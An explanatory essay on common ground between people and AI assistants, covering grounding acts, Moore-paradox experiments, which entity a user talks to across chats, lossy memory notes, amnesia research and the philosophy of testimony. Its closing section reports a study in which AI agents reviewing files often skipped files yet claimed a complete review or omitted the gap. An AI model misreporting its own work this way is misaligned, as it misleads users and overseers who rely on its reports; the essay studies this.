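People also keep track of each other's understanding by asking "which one?", saying "I see", or asking a follow-up question that shows they followed the last answer. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, call these *grounding acts*. They took transcripts of people teaching, persuading or giving emotional support, and had GPT-3.5 write the next message at each of the expert's turns. On average, its messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 28% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 11%. People asked for clarification in 3%, and GPT-3.5 never did.

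That result is dated, but researchers still rely on it, as in *Is That Clear?* (2026). Even in 2023, it depended partly on the prompt. With a different prompt, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, more than people did, though often in different places. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) cites evidence that models often ask for clarification at different points from people. *Is That Clear?* also notes that grounding establishes only that two parties understand each other well enough for their present purpose, so an assistant can ask all the right questions and still give a wrong answer.

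Counting such acts can't establish that two parties have common ground, because a model may say "I see" only because people do. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) therefore uses a task that a pair can complete only by coordinating. One partner sees a pattern of four puzzle pieces and describes it in a chat. The other has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and tries to rebuild the pattern. Forty people each did four puzzles with GPT-4.1, half giving the instructions and half following them. In half the sessions, the partner giving instructions could also see the other's progress.

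Pairs solved significantly more puzzles when they had this shared view, but they didn't improve from one puzzle to the next, even though the same pieces reappeared. In earlier studies, human pairs who lost a shared view made up for it by asking and confirming more. Here, clarifications and repairs were rarer without the view. When one person asked GPT-4.1 "is that right?", it answered that it couldn't see the person's progress and gave the next instruction. Another person told it to turn a striped piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat this in the next puzzle.

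People adapted to the model more than it adapted to them. GPT-4.1 referred to pieces by identification numbers from the software, and some participants started using these numbers too, apparently to make sure it understood. The model kept giving full descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", where a person would say "the checkerboard". Poelitz and colleagues stress that they tested a single model, which is now old. Their results are more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting how today's assistants would perform.

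### Saying it and not believing it

When the user writes "The launch is on Friday the 12th", the assistant can conclude that the user accepts the date only because people who assert something normally believe it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that a speaker who breaks this connection can produce a sentence that could easily be true but that nobody can sensibly assert, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used such sentences in *Assertion and Belief* to test whether models grasp what an assertion reveals about the speaker.

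Zheng and colleagues built sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" from 200 propositions and asked 12 models whether a speaker called Robin made sense in saying them. The models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than flat contradictions, as people do. The researchers then changed the situation, so that Robin was reading "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and adding a comment. This raised acceptance by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't, compared with 6 and 15 points for an ordinary sentence. The models therefore responded to whether Robin was asserting the sentence or reading it aloud, as well as to its wording.

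The next experiment tested how they reached these judgements. In the *Rational Speech Act* framework, a listener works out what a speaker means by asking in which situations the speaker would have chosen those words. It has three parts, in which *s* is a situation, *u* is a sentence and ∝ means "is proportional to":

- A literal listener considers every situation in which the sentence is true: L₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × [1 if *u* is true in *s*, otherwise 0].
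- A speaker chooses among the sentences that the rules of speaking allow, and prefers informative ones: S₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ [1 if the rules allow *u* in *s*, otherwise 0] × informativeness of *u*.
- A pragmatic listener reasons back from that speaker: L₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × S₁(*u* | *s*).

Suppose Robin says the sentence about the side gate, and there are four situations she might be in. Whether she would say it depends on which rule she follows when she asserts something:

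| Robin's situation | Is the sentence true? | Would she say it if she asserts only what her evidence supports? | Would she say it if she asserts only what she believes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate is closed, and she has seen it and believes it | No | No | No |
| The gate is closed, but she has no evidence and no opinion | Yes | No | No |
| The gate is closed and her evidence shows it, but she believes it is open | Yes | Yes | No |
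| The gate is open, and she is reading from a worksheet | No | Yes | Yes |

If the four situations are equally likely to begin with, the literal listener gives the second and third a probability of one half each. A listener who thinks Robin follows her evidence is left with the third and fourth, and one who thinks she follows her beliefs is left with only the fourth. The method thus gives a simple test of consistency, because a model's answers as a listener should fit its own answers as a speaker.

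Zheng and colleagues used 12 situations and ran each model with and without reasoning. Only 4 of the 24 set-ups were consistent throughout. As speakers, most models followed the belief rule, so in the third situation they had Robin say that the gate was *not* closed. But as listeners, many of the same models answered that Robin might well be in the third situation when she said the puzzling sentence. Reasoning made the mismatch worse, apparently because some models recalled a known puzzle and applied its rule instead of working out what they would say in Robin's place. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning on the first task.

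This is good evidence about how these models reach their verdicts, but it doesn't show that they do worse than people, because Zheng and colleagues didn't give people the speaker and listener tasks. Keysar's participants also knew what the director could see and didn't always use that knowledge. All 12 models were open-weight except Haiku, which is small, and larger models may differ.

### A model of the partner, or rules that give the same answers

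*The director task* (Rubio-Fernández, 2016) showed with 21 pairs of students that someone can do perfectly well at the director's game without thinking about the director. Each "follower" saw four pictures and believed that the director couldn't see the one on a grey background. All the followers clicked on the right pictures, but four of them had tried to ignore the grey square, a rule that works whatever the director is thinking.

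But in some of Rubio-Fernández's trials, the director could in fact see what was in the follower's grey square. If a follower had an orange fish on a white square and a blue fish on the grey one, the director would ask for "the orange fish", although "the fish" should have been enough for someone who saw only one. Sixteen of the 21 followers began to suspect that the director could see the grey square, which they could do only by keeping track of what the director knew. The followers who ignored the square scored just as well but did not become suspicious.

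The assistant that found three halls could use the same trick, following the rule "choose only among halls that appear in my replies" to book the right one. Suppose the user then writes, "Book the largest one, with the balcony", and only the unmentioned third hall has a balcony. An assistant that tracks what the user knows should infer that the user knows about the third hall after all, perhaps from the venue's website, while one that follows the rule would book the wrong hall or report that no hall fits.

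Several findings support the view that models follow rules. Gemini used the shared stories effectively but showed little sign of recognising that they were shared. Adding one question changed several models' answers about which block they would move, but hardly changed their answers about which block the director meant. Most models in the Moore experiment judged Robin's sentence without using their own idea of what a speaker would say.

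Other evidence favours the view that models represent their partners. *Mechanist* (2026) reports separate groups of attention heads for facts about the world, for a person's own beliefs and for beliefs that the text attributes to someone else. Attention heads are the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another. Disabling the heads confirmed what they do. The researchers found them in Pythia, a family of small research models, and reproduced the result in another family, OLMo. These findings make it less plausible that a model is only matching surface patterns when it reports what someone believes. But the tests used beliefs that were stated in the text, and people in conversation usually don't say what they are assuming.

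The setup in *TriEx* (2026) is closer to having a partner who reveals things gradually. Over repeated rounds of a game, models formed stable views of how aggressive or risk-tolerant the other players were, and their decisions changed when the researchers altered those views. However, these views were about the other players' character, not about what those players took for granted.

Models can also adapt to a partner they know only by name. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) had one model explain mathematics problems to another. Weaker solvers' accuracy rose by up to 10% when the explaining model knew which model it was helping. The explainer may have relied on what it had learned in training about that kind of model. When models had to identify each other from samples of text, they were right 33.8% of the time about models released before their own training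 data ended, but only 14.9% of the time about newer ones. Adapting to a type of partner is sensible, but it doesn't require noticing what a particular partner has misunderstood.

The contrast between rules and representations is less sharp than it seems. To apply even the rule about the halls, the assistant has to keep a record of what it has told the user, and that record is already information about the user. If the record also changes when the user mentions a balcony, and the assistant's choices change with it, then following the rule differs little from representing the user. On Armstrong's account, an assistant that responded this way would meet much of the standard for common ground. Stalnaker's definition also requires beliefs, so the dispute about whether models believe anything would remain.

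Models are much less reliable at tracking what a partner knows or accepts when they have to infer it than when the text states it. The user typed the launch date and asked for a plan based on it, so an assistant can probably keep track of the user's acceptance of the 12th about as well as it keeps track of the date itself. But the assistant would have to guess whether the user knows about the third hall, so it would do better to check: "Do you mean the larger of the two I listed? There is also a third, which is bigger." Both of them would then know about all three halls.

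## Which entity is the party, and whether it must remember

An assistant can track which halls the user has heard about only while it has a record of what it told them. Suppose the user opens a new chat the next morning and asks, "Did you book the one with the balcony?" The assistant has the same name and manner as yesterday, but the text the model receives may not mention any halls. Whether the user is still talking to the party that found the halls depends on which entity that party is.

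### From the model to the thread

Chalmers arrives at the thread by ruling out the alternatives. As Congdon reconstructs the argument, it runs roughly like this:

1. We don't talk to the model itself, because its weights are only numbers and compute nothing until hardware runs them.
2. We don't talk to a particular machine, because one machine handles many chats and a chat can move between machines.
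3. We don't talk to a *virtual instance* either. This is a running copy of the model that stays the same while the hardware beneath it changes. But a provider can switch to a different model halfway through a conversation, and the interlocutor doesn't seem to disappear.
4. What remains is the thread.

In a passage that Congdon quotes, Chalmers defines a thread as a series of instances in which each succeeds the one before. Instance I′ succeeds instance I if I′ receives the conversation so far, including I's latest input and output, as its context. Chalmers calls this *successor* relation roughly a "memory" relation. If the user gives the launch date on Monday and a different machine answers on Tuesday with Monday's messages in its context window, the user is still talking to the same thread.

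Congdon accepts most of this but doubts that a thread is a meaningful unit. GPT-5 sends some messages to a fast model and others to one that reasons for longer, and Congdon counts these as two threads within one conversation. On the definition just given they are one thread, because a successor needs the earlier conversation but not the same weights. Congdon's other example, which is harder to answer, alternates between two companies' models token by token. The text would probably still be coherent, so Congdon suggests that threads exist, if at all, only at the scale of single tokens. It is then unclear what would hold any beliefs attributed to the thread. The launch plan is less affected, since the date would stay on the 12th as long as both models worked from the same transcript.

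The definition also allows a thread to split. Software can copy a conversation, as researchers did when they asked a model for its secret word without disturbing the game. Both copies are then successors of the same instance. If the user tells one copy that the launch has moved to the 19th, both still have the agreement on the 12th in their context, but the user shares the new date with only one of them. It would therefore be odd to call them a single party.

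Chalmers compares the choice between candidates to the television series *Severance*, in which some characters have one personality at work and another at home, in the same body. Suppose a colleague tells a character's work self that the launch is on the 12th. The home self can't use this information. That fits Chalmers's sympathy for the view that psychological continuity, including memory, makes someone the same person over time. Promises are less clear, because if the work self borrows ten pounds and promises to repay it, the colleague might reasonably ask the home self for the money.

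### The illusion of a persisting interlocutor

Chalmers reports receiving hundreds of emails from people who have talked to a language model for a long time and come to regard it as at least a colleague. They often give it a name, such as "Aura", and say that it emerged gradually and has projects of its own.

According to the LessWrong essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch warns that millions of users will soon wrongly attribute consciousness to AI systems because of a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Birch argued in 2025 that a character can't have a continuous psychology if several distinct models help produce it, as typically happens on platforms like ChatGPT.

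The LessWrong essay replies that threads do persist, and compares them to an online shopping cart, which keeps its contents from one click to the next even if a different server handles each click. The comparison works well for the launch date, which only has to stay in the thread. But a shopping cart isn't conscious, so this kind of persistence doesn't support the attribution of consciousness that worries Birch.

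Another possible reply is that the character emerges from the exchange, as the user and the model each try to predict the other and to be predictable themselves. The character is then not inside any one model and could survive a change of model, but it is also partly a product of the user's expectations. If the user expects the assistant to remember that the date is provisional, that expectation may shape the character without giving the model any information about the date.

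Even if the thread is a persisting interlocutor, users can be mistaken about where it ends. The assistant in a new chat has the same name and manner, so a user may take for granted everything they settled with it the day before. None of that is common ground in the new chat unless the product has saved it. The user can make this mistake without thinking the assistant is conscious.

### What each candidate keeps

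A single thread can contain more than one persona. Congdon points out that a user can tell a model to play a villain, which immediately reverses its apparent beliefs, or to act as a Python interpreter and output only code. The thread then continues without the helpful assistant persona. One persona also appears in many threads at the same time. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), which treats the underlying model as a simulator of characters, suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory could narrow the gap between role-playing attributes such as desires and selfhood and actually having them. If so, whether a persona can be a party to common ground depends partly on how a company builds its product.

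The candidates differ in what they retain of the launch date and in what the user could hold them to:

| Candidate | What it keeps of the launch date | What the user could hold it to |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Normally nothing, since a chat doesn't change the weights | Nothing about this launch, though general faults in the model will recur in other chats |
| A running copy | The date, while it processes a request that contains it | The reply that it is producing |
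| The thread | The date and whatever the user said about it, as long as the text stays available | Consistency and corrections, whenever the user reopens it |
| The persona | Its character, and the date only where the product supplies it | Acting in character |
| The operator | Saved chats and notes, for as long as it stores them | A remedy, if it stands behind what the assistant said |

The thread is the best candidate for the entity that shares knowledge of the date with the user, and the operator is the best candidate for the one that owes the user a reminder. We rarely have to make this choice with a human colleague, because the same person heard the date, made the promise, and will still be there next week.

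Customers of large organisations are used to a similar division. A customer might tell a bank clerk on Monday to hold a transfer until Friday, then deal on Thursday with a different clerk, who has read the file. The customer builds common ground with each clerk in turn, but the contract is with the bank throughout. An assistant may be like a clerk if the operator has authorised it to speak on the operator's behalf. The user would then share knowledge of the date with the assistant but have a claim against the operator. The second clerk also depends on the file. If the first forgot to write down "until Friday", the second may release the money on Thursday in good faith.

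### Interpreting, resuming and answering

People expect a conversation partner's memory to serve several purposes, one of which is making sense of the next remark. If the user writes "Move it back a day", the assistant has to work out what "it" refers to, and the earlier messages are enough for that. The assistant doesn't need to remember being there when the user sent them, just as someone who joins an email discussion late can follow it by reading from the top.

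Resuming a conversation takes more. When the user comes back after two weeks and asks for the next step, the assistant needs to know what the two had settled and on what terms, and it needs some reason to think the user still accepts it. The assistant can get the terms from the old transcript, but it can't tell from the transcript whether the user has since called the venue and changed the date.

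A party can be answerable for a promise it doesn't remember. Someone who promised to feed a neighbour's cat and then forgot is still bound to feed it, and the neighbour is entitled to remind them. The neighbour needs some way to establish that the promise was made, and a person who still exists and can act on it. A closed thread may preserve the exact words of a promise but can't act on them. Better memory therefore helps an assistant interpret and resume a conversation, but doesn't by itself give the user anyone who will keep the promise.

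### When a conversation outgrows the window

Sterken and Kirkpatrick argue that current language models face a dilemma about how much to remember. When a conversation exceeds the context window, the oldest text drops out. The model may then lose track of whom "he" refers to or what the topic was. It may also contradict itself without noticing, for instance by recommending a solution to a technical problem that conflicts with one it recommended earlier. A model that has lost the first recommendation can't announce that it is withdrawing it, whereas a person who changes their mind can say so and let the other party revise the common ground too.

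They consider three remedies. The product can summarize the earlier conversation, but this loses nuance, and the model may choose to keep different things than the user would. The developer can enlarge the context window, but longer inputs cost more, and the model still has to work out which parts matter. Or the product can store information outside the window and retrieve it when necessary, but the result depends on how well the retrieval works.

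All three can create the opposite problem, which Sterken and Kirkpatrick call *context collapse*. The term comes from research on mass and social media, where it describes several audiences merging into one. In their example, a customer asks a support assistant about a software bug and later about a bill, and the assistant answers the billing question with steps for fixing the bug. They conclude that an assistant becomes incoherent if it remembers too little and mixes up contexts that the user keeps apart if it remembers too much.

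The companies' documents show that the first half of this dilemma has become less pressing since the paper appeared in May 2025. An ordinary conversation about a launch will never fill a window of a million tokens. The problem now arises later, in very long conversations. Summarising these is better than silently dropping the oldest messages, but it has the weakness that Sterken and Kirkpatrick find in compression.

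Summaries also make it harder to say what a thread is. On Chalmers's definition, a successor instance receives the conversational history of the instance before it. If it receives a summary instead, it inherits only part of that history, and the definition doesn't settle whether the thread continues. For common ground, it is more useful to ask which propositions the summary preserved. The launch date may still be common ground between the user and whatever is now answering, even if the reason for choosing it is not.

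The second half of the dilemma has become more important. Sterken and Kirkpatrick wrote that language models have no lasting memory beyond the context. That is still true of the model, but not of products with stored memory, such as ChatGPT. If a user is planning two launches, one for work and one for a friend's band, such a product has many chances to confuse the two.

An assistant can retain more without mixing up what it retains, so calling this a dilemma overstates the problem. A secretary with two employers can remember everything about both and keep them separate if each fact is labeled with the employer it belongs to. An assistant likewise needs labels for which project a date belongs to, who supplied it and how firm it was. More storage space doesn't guarantee that any of these labels are kept, and a very short note can omit all of them.

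### A note that lost a word

Suppose that on Monday the user writes, "Let's put the launch on Friday the 12th. That's provisional until the venue confirms." The assistant answers "Understood" and drafts a timetable. The product saves the note "Launch on the 12th" for later chats. On Thursday the user opens a new chat and writes, "Finish the invitations and send them to the printer."

Let *p* be the proposition that the launch is on the 12th, and *q* the proposition that this date is provisional. The trouble develops as follows:

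1. On Monday the user and the assistant both accept *p* for the purpose of drafting a timetable, and both accept *q*.
2. The note preserves *p* and omits *q*.
3. On Thursday the assistant accepts *p* as a settled fact, and nothing in its context window suggests *q*.
4. The user still accepts *q*, and believes that the assistant does too.

So *q* is no longer common ground, although the user presupposes that it is. The status of *p* has also changed. On Monday it was common ground for a draft, which is easy to redo. The user never accepted it for printing five hundred invitations, and expected the assistant to ask about the venue first. But the assistant has no reason to ask, so if the venue then offers only the 19th, the invitations go to the printer with the wrong date.

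A longer memory might not have prevented this. The product may have kept Monday's whole conversation, and a search of past chats might have found the message containing "provisional". But the assistant would have needed a reason to search, and the note already seemed to answer the question.

The user will probably complain, "I told you that was provisional." Whether this is true depends on what "you" refers to. If the party is the thread, the user told a different party on Monday, and Thursday's thread received only an inaccurate memo from Monday's. If the party is the operator, the complaint is true, because the operator's software received the information and then lost part of it. In ordinary use, "you" seems to refer to something that persists across chats. The product's single name and memory feature encourage this reading, so it seems fair to judge the complaint by it.

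A better note would read, "On Monday the user set the launch provisionally for the 12th, until the venue confirms." It records who set the date, that the date is provisional, and what would settle it. But this note doesn't establish common ground on Thursday, because the user may not know that it exists or what it contains. The assistant could fix that by asking, "My notes have the launch provisionally on the 12th. Has the venue confirmed?" Once the user has read this, both parties have the same information in front of them, as Fred and Barney did after Betty's joint email.

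### What people with amnesia can share

If common ground required each party to remember the conversations that built it, people who can't form such memories couldn't build lasting common ground. Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, can prevent people from forming these memories. Patients in this research score about average on intelligence tests but far below average on memory tests. *Development of shared information in communication despite hippocampal amnesia* (Hengst, Tranel and colleagues, 2006) reported that four such patients developed shared information with a familiar partner.

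Duff, Covington and colleagues (2020) describe the design in *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*. Each patient sat opposite a spouse or friend. A low barrier hid their cards from each other but not their faces. Each had a board with 12 numbered spaces and the same set of 12 cards, which showed tangrams, abstract black-and-white figures with no established names. The patient told the partner which card went in which space until the two boards matched. They did this 24 times over two days and could talk freely.

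The patients' descriptions shrank into short labels, such as "siesta man" for a figure that could be someone lying against a tree. The time and words each pair needed fell as fast as they did for healthy participants. Retention was also no worse after half an hour, after six months and, for one patient, after two years. So each pair developed an efficient shared vocabulary even though one partner had severely impaired memory for events.

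However, the patients learned little when their partners described the cards and the patients had to match them. Duff and colleagues suggest that a patient who invents "siesta man" is using associations the figure already brings to mind, whereas a partner's label may seem arbitrary. Arbitrary information is what people with this kind of damage find hardest to learn. In a study they review, researchers tried to teach eight rare words, such as "quotidian", to a patient known as HM. Healthy participants needed 7.3 attempts on average. HM learned none of the words, and the researchers estimated that he would have needed 335 attempts.

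A launch date is arbitrary in the same way, since nothing about a product suggests the 12th rather than the 19th. The tangram experiment therefore shows that some common ground can survive after a party forgets the conversation, but it gives no reason to think an agreed date would.

A speaker who says "the windmill" rather than "a windmill" signals that the listener already knows which one is meant. Duff, Gupta and colleagues found, in *The use of definite references signals declarative memory*, that the patients learned the labels at a normal rate but did not consistently use "the" in this way. *Evidence of Audience Design in Amnesia* takes this to suggest that the patients lacked explicit awareness that the knowledge was shared.

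Their partners were affected too. FORRT's *Development of shared information in communication despite hippocampal amnesia*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, cites a follow-up in which the partners did the describing. When they first mentioned a card to the person with amnesia, they used "the" or a similar form only 48% of the time, even though they had normal memories and knew the labels. They may have doubted that the person with amnesia would recognise the label as shared. If so, one person's memory problem weakened the common ground for both people.

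The patients seem to have had the label but not the belief that it was shared. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Pro used stories that another player also had but showed hardly any sign of realising that they were shared. However, the evidence for this split in amnesia is mixed. *Direct and indirect linguistic measures of common ground in dialogue studies*, a systematic review, lists some studies in which patients differed from healthy speakers only in their use of words like "the", and others in which they also needed more words and more turns. The groups in the tangram experiments were tiny, and a speaker's choice of article is only indirect evidence of what they believe.

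The closest parallel to an assistant is an eye-tracking experiment in *How Do I Remember That I Know You Know That I Know?*, in which people with hippocampal amnesia interpreted a partner's remarks about a set of objects. Their eye movements showed that they used common ground successfully when they had immediate access to the relevant information, and failed dramatically when they didn't. An assistant also does well while the conversation is in its context, but may have no access to it in a new chat.

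But the comparison with amnesia is imperfect, because practice changed the patients, whereas a conversation leaves the model unchanged and whatever survives is a record. The patients kept the labels without any written record and perhaps without knowing where they came from. A record preserves an arbitrary date much better than habit does. It can also include the fact that the user and the assistant agreed on the date together, which the patients seem to have found hard to express. So common ground probably doesn't require recalling what it was like to take part in the conversation. Access to what was agreed, and to the fact that it was agreed, matters much more.

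The patients also remained the people their partners knew. A patient who promised on Monday to bring the cards on Tuesday would still have been bound by the promise after forgetting it, and the partner could have reminded them. The experiments don't support the idea that a thread could take over such a promise from another thread just by reading a note about it.

### Writing to someone who isn't there

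A saved note is a message from one conversation to another, and Geurts doubts that messages across time can always create common ground. In one of his examples, he reads *On the Origin of Species*. Because Darwin is dead, he and Geurts can't share common ground as two living people could. A reader today can believe what Darwin believed in 1859, so perhaps the two could still have mutual beliefs across time. Geurts thinks this might be technically feasible, but he isn't sure that it makes sense. He is more doubtful about commitments. Darwin can't accept a commitment from a reader or answer to the reader for a mistake.

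Reader and author would also have different kinds of belief about each other. Philosophers call Betty's belief *de re* if she suspects a particular colleague of being a thief, and *de dicto* if she only thinks that one of her colleagues is a thief. Geurts may have beliefs about Darwin in particular, while Darwin could only have had beliefs about whoever might read the book. Merel Semeijn, whose work Geurts draws on here, discusses cases in which the reader doesn't know who the writer is. Someone who writes an anonymous fan letter still knows who will read it, but with a message in a bottle, neither person knows who the other is.

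The note about the launch is like the message in the bottle if we think of the two threads as its writer and its reader. Monday's thread left it for whichever chat came next, and Thursday's thread can identify the writer only as whatever wrote the note. Also, nobody could improve the note while the product was writing it, because products usually write such notes without showing them to the user first. In a recorded conversation that Geurts quotes, one speaker gets stuck after "That tree has, uh, uh" and the other supplies "tentworms". A user who saw the product writing "Launch on the 12th" could similarly have added "provisionally".

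But the user doesn't need the two threads to have common ground with each other. The user took part in both conversations and can tell the second thread what the first one left out. This makes a chat with stored memory a more promising case of common ground than reading Darwin, provided that the assistant mentions the note and doesn't just act on it.

A delay within a single thread can also cause misunderstanding. If a user returns to a chat after a month, the model receives the same transcript as it would after a minute, unless the product adds the current date. If the user then writes "Is everything still on track for next week?", the model may interpret "next week" as a different week from the one the user means.

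Anonymity can also affect the assistant's side. Suppose the user goes on holiday and a co-worker takes over the thread. Unless told, the assistant will treat the new messages as coming from the person who called the date provisional. It has a belief, or something like one, about whoever writes in this thread, and that person has changed. If the co-worker hasn't scrolled up to Monday's messages, they don't know that the date is provisional, and the transcript alone doesn't make it common ground between them and the assistant. They might confirm the 12th with the caterer while the assistant assumes they are waiting for the venue.

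## When an assistant's assurance can be trusted

When an assistant writes "I have checked that the venue is free", the user has to decide whether to pay a deposit based on that sentence. Philosophers of testimony, who study how people learn from what others tell them, disagree about which of two kinds of reason a speaker's word provides. The disagreement seldom matters with a colleague, because her word usually provides both, but an assistant's word may provide only one.

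### An invitation to trust

In 1946 the philosopher J. L. Austin compared saying "I know" to making a promise. Someone who has received a promise may rely on it and make promises of their own based on it. In the same way, someone who hears "I know" may say that they know too, and a speaker who said it lightly may be responsible for the trouble that follows.

In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) defends Austin by distinguishing telling someone something from merely asserting it in their presence. A speaker tells a listener that *p* when she asserts *p* to entitle him to believe it, and intends him to gain that entitlement by recognizing her aim. He doesn't have to examine her evidence or past accuracy. She has invited him to trust her, and if he does, she is partly responsible for his belief.

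Suppose a man clearly needs to know the time and a woman tells him it is noon. If he treats her remark as no reason to believe it, he slights her. He would not be slighting her if he had only overheard her telling someone else, or if he had seen her bang her watch against a lamp post, because then he would be doubting the watch rather than her.

People sometimes deliberately avoid inviting a listener's trust. In another of Hinchman's examples, Stephen thinks Anna was cruel to her mother but knows telling her so would start a row. So he muses, as if to himself, that some of her remarks seemed a bit cruel. Anna now has evidence of what he thinks, but because he hasn't told her she was cruel, she has no special right to demand that he justify it.

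Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) takes a similar position: a speaker's statement becomes a reason to believe because the speaker openly assumes responsibility for its truth. Philosophers call this the assurance view. Its defenders hold that an assurance isn't evidence. One of their arguments, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, is that a fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that someone was there whether or not they meant to leave it, while an assurance can only be given intentionally.

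Taking responsibility for a claim doesn't make it true. Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, points out that a verbal guarantee is worth nothing from a speaker who is lying, careless or incompetent. Faulkner (2021), in *The presumption of assurance*, concedes much of this and argues that being told something gives a listener a reason to believe it only once the listener trusts the telling.

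Nickel also describes how responsibility can make a speaker more accurate. The speaker knows that the listener may later ask for her reasons, so she tries to say only what she can justify. The listener knows this, which gives him a further reason to believe her. Nickel calls this pattern "dependence-responsiveness". It is probably the best reason to care about assurances, even for someone who cares only about getting the facts right.

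### A sign that is usually right

The rival view treats what people say as evidence. On one version, which the Stanford entry calls local reductionism, a listener whose friend says he has a new puppy is justified in believing it because of an inference:

1. My friend said that he got a puppy.
2. He usually tells the truth, especially about things like this.
3. So he got a puppy.

The listener needs support for the second step that doesn't rest on anyone's word, such as having visited on earlier occasions and seen the puppy. Critics object that people often lack such support, for example when they ask a stranger in a foreign city for directions. They add that, by this standard, young children would rarely be justified in believing their parents.

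On a related view, testimonial reliabilism, a listener's belief is justified if the processes that produced it are reliable, even if the listener has no argument for it. Those processes may include both how the speaker came to say it and how well the listener spots falsehoods. The Stanford entry illustrates this with a pair of cases from Sanford Goldberg. Fred, a highly reliable speaker, tells Wilma that Barney has been at a conference all day. In the first case, Fred knows this. In the second, he makes it up, for once, and it happens to be true. Wilma has the same reasons for believing him in both cases, but she seems to acquire knowledge only in the first.

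In the second case, an assistant writes "I have checked" without having looked. If the hall happens to be free, the user's belief is true but isn't knowledge, and the user can't tell from the reply that the assistant never looked.

The strongest objection to the assurance view also comes from a comparison. A friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn eavesdrops. You and Evelyn know the same things about your friend and judge honesty equally well. Your friend assured you and not her, yet it is hard to see why your belief would be better supported than hers. If it isn't, the assurance gives you a right to complain but no extra reason to think the shop is open.

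### If nobody has given their word

Suppose that a model can't commit itself, perhaps because it has nothing to lose by being wrong. On the assurance view, the assistant then isn't inviting the user to take its word that the hall is free, so the user loses one kind of reason to believe it. On the evidence view, much less is lost, because the assistant's sentence can be a good sign that the hall is free even if no one vouches for it, as a barometer can be a good sign of rain.

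Hinchman describes testimony as inviting a relation of trust "over and above mere reliance", and the distinction fits assistants well. A user can rely on an assistant about bookings because it has been right about them before. Trusting it, in this sense, would mean treating it as having taken on part of the responsibility. If the assistant turns out to be wrong, a user who only relied on it has misjudged a source, while one who trusted it has also been let down.

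The user is in some ways like Evelyn, who has words to go on but no assurance. But the speaker she overheard was answerable to someone and probably took care for that reason. We can't assume that the same pressure acts on a model. Training can also affect what a model reports, and some of the evidence below suggests that it has pushed models to sound as if they have finished the work. A colleague's firm "I have checked" is a sign of extra care, but an assistant may say it only because such sentences earned good ratings.

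Some philosophers hold that we may believe what we are told without evidence that the speaker is reliable, unless we have a reason for doubt. In the usual counterexample, from Jennifer Lackey, aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English, and it would be irrational for the finder simply to believe it. We know more about a new assistant, since it comes from a known company and other people have used it. But a user who knows how often such systems misreport their own work has a reason to doubt at least what the assistant says about its work.

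### "The venue is free"

Taken by itself, an assistant's assurance that a hall is free next Friday is a claim about the world, and it is reliable if it comes from a current and accurate booking calendar. A track record helps only if it covers the same kind of claim. If an assistant is always right about capital cities, that gives the user little reason to believe it about the hall. The record also applies only to a particular combination of model and tools. If the operator changes the model or the connection to the calendar fails, the old record is no longer much evidence of reliability, even though the assistant keeps its name and manner.

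A case in the Stanford entry shows why it is hard in practice to know which assurances to trust. Rebecca, a reliable speaker, tells you that the traffic on one motorway is bad. Umar, an unreliable one, tells you that another is clear. You have no idea which of them is the better source. An assistant's reply can present the same problem in consecutive sentences, one copied from a venue's calendar and the other guessed, both stated with the same confidence. The reply should therefore show where each sentence came from.

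The user can check the claim by opening the calendar or phoning the venue. An assistant that links to the calendar makes this easy and also stops asking for the user's trust. In one of Hinchman's examples, someone says that philosophers discussed the Liar Paradox long before St Paul, then adds "don't take my word for it" and names the ancient book to look in. That speaker still asserts the claim but no longer asks to be trusted, which seems the right approach for an assistant that may be unable to accept trust.

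Unlike a link, a good human informant adjusts her assurance to the listener's needs. In a case that Nickel takes from Krista Lawlor, Serena assures Henrik that some leftovers are still edible. Nickel imagines that Henrik instead reads her belief off a brain scanner. He would learn less from the scanner, because his standards may be stricter than hers (he may recently have had food poisoning), and a considerate speaker would take that into account. Similarly, "free" can mean that nobody has a confirmed booking, while the user needs to know that nobody has a provisional one either. The assistant should say which of these it looked up.

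### "I have checked"

This sentence is about the assistant's own act, so the venue's calendar can't confirm it. The evidence is in the record of what the software did. In 2026 several groups compared such records with what agents reported. (An agent here is a model that works through a task by using tools, most often to write or review software.)

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as a company's billing code or a set of mathematical proofs. The tasks were long but feasible, all the files fitted into each model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it had reached the model. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9%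 of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted the gap.

The models differed in how they misled:

| Model | Reviews that left files untouched | Of these: admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
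| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 35% | 13% | 52% |

Grok seldom made a false claim of completeness, but its responses usually didn't address completeness at all. Opus's responses always did, and were wrong more often than not. The two models are similarly misleading for a user who takes silence to mean that everything is done.

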